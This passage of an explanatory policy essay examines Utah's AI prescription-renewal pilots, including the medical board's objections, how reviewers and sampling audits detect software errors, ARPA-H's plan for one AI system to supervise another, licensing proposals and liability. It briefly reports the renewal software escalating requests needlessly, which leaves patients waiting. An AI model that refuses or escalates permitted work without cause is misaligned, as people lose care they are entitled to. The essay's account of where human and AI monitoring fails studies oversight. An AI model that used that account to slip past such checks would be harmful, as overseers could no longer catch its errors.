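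The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare. They may have been scrupulous, but their employer can drop their review only if they agree with its software often enough. Fierce Healthcare also describes the sample as small, and the percentages were published without the number of cases. How much the percentages can prove depends heavily on that number. At 100 recommended renewals, 91% agreement would mean 9 disagreements, and at 1,000 it would mean 90.

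Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Utah has since started one. The state's slides list a third-party evaluation and outside validation of the company's data among the improvements to the pilot. They also list Mello as a member of the state's health care AI advisory group.

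The office called the excess caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That is right for safety, and even with the unnecessary escalations, physicians would handle 28% of requests instead of all of them. But 87 patients in the table wait for a physician they didn't need, and waiting is also risky if the medicine is an anticoagulant and the patient has run out.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

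The most serious challenge to the programme came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which wrote to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy on April 20, 2026, and strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Some accounts, including The Insider's, place the letter in March, but it is dated April 20 and the state answered it the next day. The confusion may come from a March board meeting where the head of the AI office explained the pilot.

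The board complained that nobody had consulted it and that it learned of the agreement only when the system was already live. It also objected on medical grounds. In its view, every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses, and look for side effects, contraindications and new interactions. Without that, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The medical complaint describes good practice more accurately than usual practice. A doctor who prescribes several refills authorises months of supply in advance without reassessing the patient, and the board doesn't object to that in its letter. But the doctor has normally met the patient and chosen the interval before the next reassessment. Doctronic's software adds another interval after that one runs out.

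The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office answered that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the state had no financial interest in the outcome, and that the board's role was advisory. In a footnote, they objected that the board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

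This is a fairly persuasive reason not to stop the first phase, since a patient is not in obvious danger when software drafts a renewal and a physician approves it. But the board was objecting to the plan to remove physician review later, and having that review now is a poor argument for removing it. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians (ACP) also acknowledged the review in the current phase but objected to the goal of later doing without it.

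The board largely got the consultation it wanted. The reply didn't dispute that the board had been told late, and it promised more involvement in future. The board now has a working group on AI that meets the office regularly and comments on new proposals, so doctors will see the next agreements before patients do. There are about 40 proposals, according to the state's slides, which is a heavy load for a small group with other duties.

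### Extra rules for anticoagulants

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the office proposed extra safeguards for some of the drugs that worried the boards. The strictest apply to the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. Besides the questions before each refill and the physician visit at around day 90, the memorandum would limit the first supply to 30 days and require a physician's review twice a year after that.

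The questions also cover signs of a bleed inside the skull. That matters for Ben, who might first mention his headache while renewing his apixaban. If the headache is new and severe, he should go to an emergency department instead of waiting for the physician who receives the escalated request.

One gap in the proposal is that ticagrelor, which works much like clopidogrel, is on the formulary but not among the drugs with the extra questions. The proposal also includes no screening for people who renew an NSAID. The software must ask Ben whether he has started taking ibuprofen if he requests apixaban, but he has to rely on the general interaction check if he renews an old ibuprofen prescription, although the danger is the same.

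The memorandum also weakens one of its own arguments. The office reasons that software can manage without a full medical record partly because the formulary leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It then asks for current laboratory results for patients on the three clotting drugs, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. All four drugs were on the formulary at the time. The new rules are sensible, but they suggest that the original selection was less cautious than the office believed.

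It is unclear how much of this is in force. The office's FAQ lists the removal of flecainide among the changes to the Doctronic contract, but it doesn't list the anticoagulant rules. The slides for the medical board refer to a "clarification of process on certain drugs", which may mean the same safeguards.

### More companies, and the first new prescriptions

Utah has approved two other renewal programmes. Legion Health's covers only non-controlled psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce presents it as a response to the state's shortage of mental health care. It has a 12-month term and, like Doctronic's programme, phased review by clinicians. August AI's programme operates under the general rules for these pilots. The number of medicines covered ranges from roughly 20 to roughly 200, depending on the company.

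Having several companies creates a small new risk that software will miss a drug interaction. Many of the antidepressants that Legion can renew carry a warning about use with triptans, because both act on serotonin. Carla could get her antidepressant through Legion and her rizatriptan through Doctronic. Doctronic's software would find the antidepressant in Surescripts once a pharmacy had supplied it. If Carla made both requests on the same evening, the antidepressant might not be listed yet, and the software would depend on her to mention it.

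In October 2026 the state went further, with pilots in which software assesses a new complaint. Stevens (2026) reported the launch on October 5 in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. One company, Expect Fitness, offers physical therapy after childbirth and prescribes nothing. The other, Nolla Health, uses software to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels for it. These are the first new prescriptions in the programme.

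Nolla's software may choose among first-line treatments for the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order tablets, hormonal treatments or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects. Fixed rules exclude anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

Review is also stricter than for renewals. According to the FAQ, in the first stage two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. To move on, the software must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians and miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". The office gives no other indication of the size of this stage. In the next stage, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they go to the pharmacy. In the last stage, they audit at least 10% a month and review every case with an adverse event or a clinical disagreement.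 A severe adverse event at any time pauses the automatic route and brings back full review.

Doctronic's results from its first five months would pass that agreement test, at 97%, if a second reviewer's approval can override the first reviewer's doubts, and fail it, at 91%, if it can't. Nolla and the state will face the same question because two physicians review each acne case. If each physician agreed with the software in 96% of cases and their disagreements with it were independent, at least one would agree in 99.8% of cases, but both would agree in only 92.2%. Whether the software met the 95% threshold would therefore depend on which of these figures the state decided to count.

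TechTarget reports that Mello had warned about *scope creep*, in which a company significantly changes a tool after its approval without the scrutiny that the first version received. The move from renewals to first prescriptions within a year only partly fits that description, because Nolla needed its own agreement and got tougher terms. A better example would be Doctronic replacing the language model behind its software halfway through the phases, because the review of 250 prescriptions would then apply to a system no longer in use.

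Nolla's is the pilot closest to a request for headache medicine, because the patient arrives with a complaint and no prescription. But acne is easier in almost every respect. It is visible in a photograph, it gets worse slowly, and the permitted treatments interact with few other medicines because they mostly stay on the skin. A person with mild acne who gets the wrong cream can try another a couple of months later. None of Utah's programmes treats new headaches, and the office says all of them have excluded emergency and acute care.

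*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI as the four pilots in early October, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Doctronic's agreement lasts 12 months from the last signature, until October 24, 2026. It allows a single extension of up to a year, although the office says in its FAQ that it can grant participants up to two. The office hasn't announced a decision on extending Doctronic's agreement, and says it still has to decide on any continuation.

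## How much evidence would justify removing the clinician's check?

Whether a few hundred reviewed prescriptions are enough depends on how many serious errors the reviewers would have stopped, and on what their reviews cost. For any group of patients, it makes sense to drop the check when

(serious errors without it − serious errors with it) × harm per error < cost of the check.

A *serious error* here is a wrong decision that could put somebody in hospital or kill them. Both error rates are per request. The harm is the average across all serious errors, in money, including those that happened to hurt nobody. The cost of the check covers the clinician's fee, the patient's time, any harm from waiting, and the treatment that some people go without because they would have to see someone. Any decision to keep or drop the check implies a price for a stroke, uncomfortable as it is to set one.

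The error rates and harms in the table are invented for illustration. The cost of the check is FDA's central estimate of what a buyer saves by not having to see a prescriber, rounded to $34.

| Request | Extra serious errors without the check | Average harm per error | Expected harm per request | Cost of the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, paracetamol | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $1 | $34 |
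| Carla, rizatriptan 5 mg | 1 in 1,000 | $30,000 | $30 | $34 |
| Ben, ibuprofen | 1 in 50 | $5,000 | $100 | $34 |

For Ana, the extra errors would have to be 34 times as common for the check to be worthwhile, so deciding her case doesn't require a precise study.

The costs and benefits of the check are close in Carla's case, so small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. Suppose one patient in ten would rather go without a migraine drug than see a clinician, and each of them loses the equivalent of $200. That adds $20 to the cost of the check, and dropping it looks right. If the software's extra errors were twice as common as assumed, the expected harm would be $60 and the check would be worth keeping after all. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that physicians also use an expiring prescription to get patients in for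 a visit and look at their other health problems. Losing those visits is another harm of removing the check, though it is hard to put a dollar value on.

At these figures, the check is worth its cost for Ben, but refusing ibuprofen and offering paracetamol costs even less. Either option requires the software to know that he takes apixaban. If he forgets to mention it and no record shows it, the software can't distinguish him from an older Ana. The error rate for "people like Ana" must therefore count everyone the software mistakes for her, including someone like Dev who types only "bad headache".

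Pooling all patients would be a mistake for a similar reason. Among 990 Anas and 10 Bens, the expected harm without checks is $1,990 and the checks cost $34,000, so the pooled calculation favours dropping every check. That would put the ten Bens at risk for the other patients' convenience. The software should apply the inequality separately to any groups it can tell apart.

### Compared with whom?

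The number of serious errors that occur with the check in place depends on who does the checking. An ideal doctor has the full record, asks every relevant question and is never in a hurry, but a typical doctor may approve a renewal from a queue without asking anything. Some patients have no doctor, so their alternative to the software is reading the packet or getting no help.

The fairest comparison is with the care the patient would otherwise get, which is a supermarket shelf for Ana and an ordinary, hurried renewal for Carla. But if software is compared with no care wherever doctors are scarce, fairly poor software will pass there, and people in those places could be left with it indefinitely. For emergencies, the ideal doctor is a reasonable standard everywhere, because any competent doctor would tell Dev to call an ambulance and the software can easily do the same.

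Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and Vinod Khosla, a technology investor, argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) that language models already match or beat doctors at tasks such as taking a history and prescribing according to guidelines. They also argue that a human who corrects a better system is likely to make its results worse. If they are right, the left side of the inequality is negative, and the check isn't worth having even if it costs nothing.

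The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose software gets 10 decisions in 1,000 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 5 of those but also overturns 1% of the 990 right ones leaves about 15 errors. But the errors aren't equally bad. If the reviewer can only refuse a medicine or ask for more information, wrongly delaying Ana's paracetamol does less harm than missing an error that could put Ben in hospital.

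The evidence that software outperforms clinicians is also weaker than the essay suggests. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists studies in which models match or outperform clinicians, but notes that most used written cases and don't establish safety in real care. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that quality improvement in medicine has a long history of raising scores on measurable steps without improving health. His example is the Kenyan trial of a language model in primary care, where clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans better but treatment failed for just as many patients.

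In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, took the opposite position from Emanuel and Khosla, saying that physicians have to be in the loop. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Probably no one would, but that argument is about patients like Dev and has little bearing on whether a doctor needs to approve Ana's paracetamol.

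### What a clean record proves

Finding no serious error in 250 of a program's decisions is less reassuring than it sounds. A program that made a serious error once in every 250 decisions, on average, would still have a 37% chance of producing that result.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the *rule of three*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains it to surgeons, using a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. If the true risk is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, and for more than about 30 cases the answer is close to

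p = 3 ÷ n.

If 250 cases contain no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 1.2%, or about 1 in 83. Showing that serious errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no serious errors, or roughly 47,000 cases if one error turns up.

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 120 in 1,000. Surgeons had been recommending the technique based on such reports.

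At $34 each, 30,000 reviews would cost about $1 million, which a national service could afford. Getting enough cases of the right kind is harder. If one in 100 people who ask for a headache medicine takes an anticoagulant, 30,000 requests would include about 300 such people. Finding no errors among them would show only that the error rate for people like Ben is below 1%. A trial that recruited anticoagulant users would provide far more information about that rate from the same number of reviews.

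The upper bound is also easy to misuse. It shows how high the rate could be, but the inequality should use the expected rate. Putting 1.2% into Carla's row would give an expected harm of $360 and keep the check in place, however good the software was. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire in decisions, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". They recommend a Bayesian calculation, which combines earlier evidence with the new results.

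If earlier evidence about Carla's kind of renewal amounted to one serious error in 1,000 cases, another 250 cases without one would lower the estimate to 1 in 1,250 and the expected harm to $24. Without earlier evidence, the method is much less helpful. Two standard starting assumptions for that situation give estimates of about 0.4% and 0.2% after the same 250 cases, and this twofold difference comes entirely from the choice of assumption.

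A company might pick earlier evidence that favors its product. To guard against this, a regulator could, for example, accept results for the same software and the same drugs in another state but reject exam scores. It would still be sensible to look at the upper bound before removing a check where an error could kill, because the reviews can continue until the bound falls.

### Why agreement with doctors is not safety

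Pilots usually report an *agreement rate*, the share of the software's decisions that reviewing clinicians say they would also have made. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of this rate. If clinicians agree with 95 decisions out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. A system with a true rate of 90% would reach 95 or more by luck in about one out of 17 samples of that size. With 950 agreements in 1,000, the range narrows to between 93.5% and 96.2%.

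But the larger problem is that doctors are sometimes wrong. If they are right in 95% of cases, software that is always right agrees with them 95% of the time, while software that copies all their mistakes agrees 100% of the time. An agreement rate above 95% would therefore mean that the software is repeating some of their mistakes.

An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. One program might differ from doctors in 100 cases out of 1,000, always about whether to supply 60 or 90 days of tablets. Another could differ in only 30 cases, including a brain bleed that it treated as a migraine. The second program has the higher agreement rate, 97% against 90%, but nobody should let it work alone. Anyone judging such a pilot needs to read the disagreements one by one, starting with the most serious.

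Reviewers may also agree with the software because they have already seen its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, without a wrong suggestion | Correct ratings, with a wrong suggestion |
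| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Reading mammograms isn't much like approving renewals, and the "AI" was simulated, but the size of the drop is still alarming. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy below what people managed without advice. It also reports that adding an explanation doesn't reliably help and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

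However, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real consultations, found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment and the notes of those who had not. This makes wholesale copying unlikely. It is weaker evidence of what physicians do in the few cases where the chatbot is badly wrong, because those cases would hardly affect the average.

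Physicians in a pilot can record their own decisions before seeing the software's, which would deal with much of this problem. The pilot's organizers can also plant made-up cases containing errors, such as a renewal of 10 mg rizatriptan for a patient on propranolol, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 60 out of 100, a clean record from those reviewers is much weaker evidence than it seemed.

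### Finding one error among 10,000 decisions

Once software works alone, clinicians typically review a sample of its decisions. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions a month, one of which is a serious error, and clinicians review a random 10%. Each month's error has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so it takes ten months on average for a reviewer to see one. With a 5% sample, it takes twenty. If reviewers notice only half of the errors they see, the average time to catch one doubles.

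Reviewers can see more of the serious errors in the same number of cases if they select some cases by risk. In an invented example, 300 of the 10,000 decisions involve anticoagulants or other risky combinations, and half of the serious errors occur among them. Reviewers who look at all 300, plus a random 700 of the rest, see about 54% of the serious errors, compared with 10% if they choose all 1,000 cases at random. Some random review is still necessary because it is the only way to find errors where nobody expected them.

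Working backwards from harm would help too. A service that could match its decisions with hospital records could look up everyone admitted with a bleed, a stroke or a heart attack within 30 days of a request. It would find some errors that no reviewer could have recognised from the file alone, including those involving patients like Dev who had bought paracetamol.

### Why three checks can miss the same patient

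A designer might accept that each safeguard is imperfect and add more of them. If the software, a second program and a pharmacist each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and their misses are independent, all three miss only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the checks fail independently. Suppose that 1,000 people who take anticoagulants ask for ibuprofen, and 5% of them don't mention the anticoagulant and have no record of it. None of the checks can catch those 50 people. Among the other 950, the checks together miss about one. That makes 51 people missed, roughly fifty times as many as we would expect from multiplying the checks' miss rates.

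A fourth check of the same kind would hardly help, because it would still miss the same 50 cases. A new source of information could help more. If the software asked people to photograph every medicine box in the house, and the photographs revealed the anticoagulant in half of those cases, this would prevent about 25 errors, more than any number of extra reviewers could prevent by reading the same file.

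The same problem will affect ADVOCATE, the most ambitious plan for letting one AI system supervise another. This programme of ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds medical research, aims to build an AI system that manages heart failure and can change prescriptions, and a second one that monitors it. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) requires developers to train the two independently, partly so that the supervisor doesn't simply approve whatever the first system proposes. The supervisor decides whether an action may proceed or must go to a clinician.

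Training the two systems separately should reduce shared reasoning mistakes, but both rely on the same patient's answers and the same hospitals' records. According to ARPA-H, Stanford University is building the supervisor with three stages: an outlier filter, a set of rules and an auditing program. None of these can detect a drug that nobody has entered. Heart-failure patients under regular care have fairly full records, so missing drug information is less of a problem for them than for a new user who asks an app for ibuprofen.

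### Counting what happens to patients

ADVOCATE is also useful as an example of demanding evidence in stages. In the first two years, the patient-facing system has to meet these targets:

| Measure | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriate actions, including prescriptions | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Appropriate judgement of urgency | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Serious errors | Under 5% | Under 3% |
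| Quality of diagnosis and treatment | No worse than cardiologists, on synthetic data | No worse than cardiologists, with simulated patients |

A 3% limit on serious errors would be far too high for unsupervised use. It would allow up to 300 serious errors a month among 10,000 decisions, and by the rule of three, a developer could meet it with as few as 100 cases if none had a serious error. The limit is more defensible as a condition for starting a closely watched study, which is how the programme uses it. In the last phase, health systems randomly assign patients to the AI system or usual care, then count hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events.

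ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the results independently of the developers. Kaiser Permanente, one of the health systems, will also run the software in *shadow mode*, where it makes decisions that nobody acts on. But the teams must submit their product to FDA within 24 months of the award, before the randomised comparisons are due to finish.

Heart failure suits this kind of trial because bad outcomes are common. If 20% of patients went into hospital over the study period, about 2,600 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall to 17%. Headache is far harder to study this way because serious harm is rare. If serious harm doubled from 1 in 10,000 requests to 2 in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect it.

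So no ordinary trial will show that software is as safe as a clinician for headache medicines. A trial of a few thousand people could measure more common outcomes, such as whether the pain went away, how many days a month people took painkillers afterwards, and how many gave up when the software sent them to a clinician. It should count the people the software refused as well as those it served, because a program can look very safe by turning away everyone who is ill. Evidence about the rare harms would have to come from deliberately recruiting people like Ben, from actors who describe the symptoms of a brain bleed in their own words, and from hospital records after the software is released.

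### Licences for software

Several recent proposals would give software more autonomy in steps, much as newly qualified doctors gain it. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) states that software should gain autonomy through accumulated evidence and real review outcomes. Even at the highest level of autonomy it proposes, software could act only in clearly defined uses and under continued supervision.

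*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes a licensing process that closely follows the training of doctors. According to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, software would pass a national exam and then a supervised "residency" in accredited health systems. It would get a licence for particular functions and patients, and take updated tests every year. A board could put the software on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke its licence.

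Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in April 2026. Software would have to achieve at least the median score of recent human candidates on the US medical licensing exams, and clinicians would then review its work on a set number of patients. Bergman told Penn LDI that a licensed system in a rural clinic might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. Emanuel's later essay with Khosla can be reconciled with the proposal if good software eventually stops needing supervision.

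Passing an exam is weak evidence for removing the clinician's check. Human candidates who pass also know a great deal that the exam doesn't test, such as that a frightened patient may leave things out, and an AI that passes may not. Even if the AI gives no dangerous answers to 300 exam questions, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be 1 in 100. The important evidence would come from the supervised stage, and its strength would depend on how many patients that stage includes and which ones.

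The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law for states, is more permissive. It offers a provisional licence, normally for two years, during which the state may require physicians to review a number of cases that it sets. The software then gets a full licence if it meets or exceeds "human benchmarks". The act's list of definitions doesn't explain that term, so a state could compare the software with a specialist or with a doctor working through refill requests.

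The act also shifts the burden of proof. A general rule that materially restricts such software would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients. If the state misses its deadline for a decision, an applicant that swears it meets the minimum requirements gets a temporary provisional licence. The Cicero Institute correctly argues that delay harms patients too, and the right side of the inequality includes that harm. But when serious errors occur once in 10,000 requests, it takes a long time to gather substantial evidence of them, and patients would be exposed to them in the meantime. The state could still suspend an individual company's licence.

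### After an update

All of this evidence concerns one version of the software. A new language model is probably better on average, but it may fail on patients the old one handled well. The annual test that Bressman and colleagues propose is too infrequent for models that change several times a year.

Collecting all the evidence again after each update would be wasteful. The company could keep past requests and run the new version on them. If 300 of 30,000 decisions changed, clinicians could examine those 300 closely. This replay would miss any change in patients' answers. The new version might word the question about other medicines differently, and Ben might then answer it differently. A period in shadow mode with real patients would test that.

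The software's design affects how much needs retesting after an update. UpDoc, one of the three teams building ADVOCATE's patient-facing system, has a diabetes app that separates conversation from dosing. In its new system, clinician-built rules will check every action the language model proposes, according to ARPA-H. Updating the model can't change those rules, so the company can focus its retesting on whether the new model still collects the right facts.

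Companies that rent a language model have less control. The Cicero Institute's model law would require them to keep a record of every version for two years so that investigators can replay a decision. But it exempts components that the company can't access, such as general-purpose language models. In many products, the language model is the part most likely to have caused an error, and its supplier may have changed it since.

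Using the system in a new place also requires new evidence. Bergman mentions the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for predicting dangerous infections, as an example of how a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results in another hospital's patients.

### When to bring the check back

A service should decide in advance what would make it restore the check, because after an accident everybody involved has a reason to call it a one-off. The obvious trigger is a death or serious injury that the software's decision helped to cause, and Utah's acne pilot already has a similar trigger. The service could also restore the check earlier, if pharmacists reject more of the prescriptions, the share of cases that the software escalates suddenly drops, or the software fails any planted case like Dev's.

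How many errors should restore the clinician's check depends on how many decisions reviewers see. Suppose the service makes 10,000 decisions a month and the acceptable rate is 1 serious error in 10,000. If reviewers saw every decision, one error in a month would be unremarkable, and four or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If they saw a random 10% sample, they would expect to find one error every ten months. They would find two or more in the same month by chance less than once in 200 months, so two errors are enough to restore the check while somebody investigates.

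The response can be narrower than a shutdown. If both errors involved anticoagulants, clinicians can take over requests involving those drugs while the system keeps handling requests like Ana's. ADVOCATE's supervisor is supposed to react even faster, by stopping the patient-facing system and switching it to a safe mode when its clinical reasoning gets worse.

Restoring the check also requires available clinicians. At five minutes each, 10,000 requests a month would take more than 800 hours to review, which is the work of about six full-time clinicians. A company that had stopped employing clinicians would have to turn patients away until it found some.

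## Who is responsible when the medicine is wrong?

Even a well-tested service will eventually harm somebody, and that person will need to know who pays. In an interview quoted in Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), Alan Smith, the head of Utah's medical licensing board, asked who is liable when a refill causes problems. He was speaking for himself rather than the board.

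Suppose Ben uses Doctronic in Utah to renew a doctor's prescription for ibuprofen, after physicians have stopped checking each renewal in advance. The software fails to act on the fact that he also takes apixaban, a pharmacy supplies the tablets, and ten days later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. He could bring claims against the company that built the software, the physician named on the prescription, the pharmacist and the manufacturer of the ibuprofen.

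### What Ben would have to prove

*Malpractice* is negligence by a professional. Ben would have to show that the professional owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and injured him as a result. A bad outcome alone is not enough. He would normally need another professional to testify about what competent care requires.

*Product liability* is about the thing that caused the harm. Ben would have to show that a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning made the product defective, and that the defect injured him. Under strict product liability, he wouldn't need to prove that anyone was careless. However, American courts developed these rules for physical goods and don't agree on whether they cover software.

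| Defendant | Ben's best argument | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software company | Its design lacked a reliable check for anticoagulants, which hospital software has had for decades | If a court decides that software isn't a product, he has to prove carelessness |
| Named physician | The renewal went out on the physician's authority | The physician never saw the request |
| Pharmacist | The pharmacy's own records listed apixaban | A different pharmacy may have supplied the apixaban |
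| Ibuprofen manufacturer | The warning never reached anyone who could act on it | The drug worked as intended, and its label warns about anticoagulants |

The claim against the manufacturer is the weakest. US courts generally let the maker of a prescription drug meet its duty to warn by warning the prescriber, who is supposed to weigh the warning for the patient. That reasoning applies poorly when software approves the renewal, because no prescriber considers the warning. But the leaflet that comes with prescription ibuprofen also mentions anticoagulants, so Ben would struggle to show that he wasn't warned.

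All four claims require proof of causation, which is difficult because apixaban can cause a bleed by itself. If ibuprofen makes a bleed R times as likely, the share of bleeds among people taking both drugs that would not have happened without the ibuprofen is roughly

1 − 1 ÷ R.

If R is 1.5, that share is only a third. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. On these statistics alone, R would have to be above 2. Ben's case could be stronger if his doctors found the kind of ulcer that ibuprofen typically causes. In a claim against the physician, he would also have to show that a review would have prevented the renewal. If apixaban was missing from the record, a physician who read it might also have approved the renewal.

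Ben's own conduct also matters, because Utah law reduces a patient's damages by the patient's share of the fault and allows none if that share is half or more. If the software clearly asked him about anticoagulants and he said no, he could lose much of his claim. A record of the exact questions and answers would therefore be some of the most important evidence.

### The physician who never saw the request

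Every prescription in Utah's pilots is issued under a licensed physician's name. The Utah Office of AI Policy presents this as a guarantee that a practitioner is accountable for each order. In its current *Terms of Service*, Doctronic accepts that the patient has a physician-patient relationship with the named physician, and that each renewal is the practice of medicine by that physician. This applies "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". Ben would therefore have little trouble showing that the physician owed him a duty.

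Ben would find it harder to show that the physician breached the duty of care. He could argue that approving a prescription without looking at it is negligent in itself. The physician would answer that the state had authorised this arrangement. Utah's promise not to discipline physicians who only lend their names doesn't protect them from a lawsuit, because the office says its agreements affect only the state's administrative enforcement. Still, a jury might see the state's approval as a sign that the physician had acted reasonably.

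Ben has a better argument against the physician if the software's protocol for renewing ibuprofen didn't exclude people on anticoagulants. The physician had time to study the protocol, and a competent doctor would expect that exclusion, so Ben could argue that the physician was negligent before Ben opened the app. But if the protocol was sound and the software failed to follow it, the fault seems to lie much more with the company.

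### How Doctronic's terms changed

In the programme's first months, Doctronic's terms would have given the company a defence against almost any claim. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", according to the May memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. They also said the service created no doctor-patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, Ben would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. Stanford Law School had already pointed out in March that these disclaimers left it unclear who was accountable for errors.

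The cap would have hurt Ben even more because, under Utah's rules on shared fault, each defendant pays only for its own share. Suppose Ben's losses are $100,000, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the company, 20% each to the physician and the pharmacist, and 10% to Ben. Without the cap, he would receive $90,000. If the court enforced the cap, the company would pay $200 instead of $50,000, the physician and the pharmacist would still pay $20,000 each, and Ben would receive $40,200. Courts are often reluctant to let health providers escape liability this way, but Ben would have had to persuade the court not to enforce the cap.

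The office reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice waiver altogether, and removing both the cap and the denial of a doctor-patient relationship for renewals. A new version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* had made most of these changes by late June. The current terms keep them, but treat renewals very differently from the company's free chatbot.

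| | Terms criticised in May | Renewals now | Free chatbot now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malpractice waiver | Yes | No | In effect yes: the company denies all liability for losses from the chatbot's answers |
| Doctor-patient relationship | Denied | Accepted | Denied |
| Limit on what the company pays | Greater of $200 or six months of fees | The limits of its insurance | Greater of $200 or six months of fees |

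The new limit for renewals is a big improvement, but it isn't quite what the office asked for. Utah requires each company to self-insure or to carry insurance that explicitly covers clinical risks from AI. Doctronic's terms don't state the size of its policy, so a patient can't tell what the limit is in dollars. If a company with a clause like Doctronic's self-insured, it would be unclear whether there was any limit.

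A limit tied to insurance is also riskier for patients when software makes the decisions, because one fault can injure many people. Suppose a faulty update harms 40 patients, each of whom loses $100,000, and the policy pays at most $1 million in total. If the limit covers all their claims together, as the word "aggregate" in the terms may imply, each patient gets $25,000.

Patients still agree to settle disputes with Doctronic through individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. They can opt out in writing within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms, but few people read terms that closely while renewing a prescription. The Utah Office of AI Policy says that patients keep all their traditional legal remedies. Ben would keep his malpractice claim but lose the jury and the chance to join a class action. Arbitration is also usually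 private, so other patients might never learn what went wrong.

A patient who asks the free chatbot for something for a headache and buys the suggested ibuprofen at a supermarket has the fewest checks on the choice of medicine and the weakest claim if it is wrong. Ben could have taken the same tablets this way and had the same bleed, but he would have had no named physician or pharmacist to sue, and the terms would still have included the denial of liability and the $200 cap. Users also agree to check the chatbot's answers promptly with a clinician and not to use it to manage neurological disorders, which would include Carla's migraine.

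### Whom clinicians would hold responsible

Clinicians worry that the blame will fall on them. In June 2026, LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US prescribers about cases where software issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. Three quarters were physicians, most of the others were nurse practitioners, and 86% already used AI at work. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient.

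The case had four versions. In two, the software acted alone, with either high or low confidence. In the other two, it reported its confidence and escalated the case to a clinician, who agreed with the prescription. In every version, the three organisations received more responsibility on average than the two individuals. The gap was smallest when the software had low confidence and a clinician approved its choice anyway.

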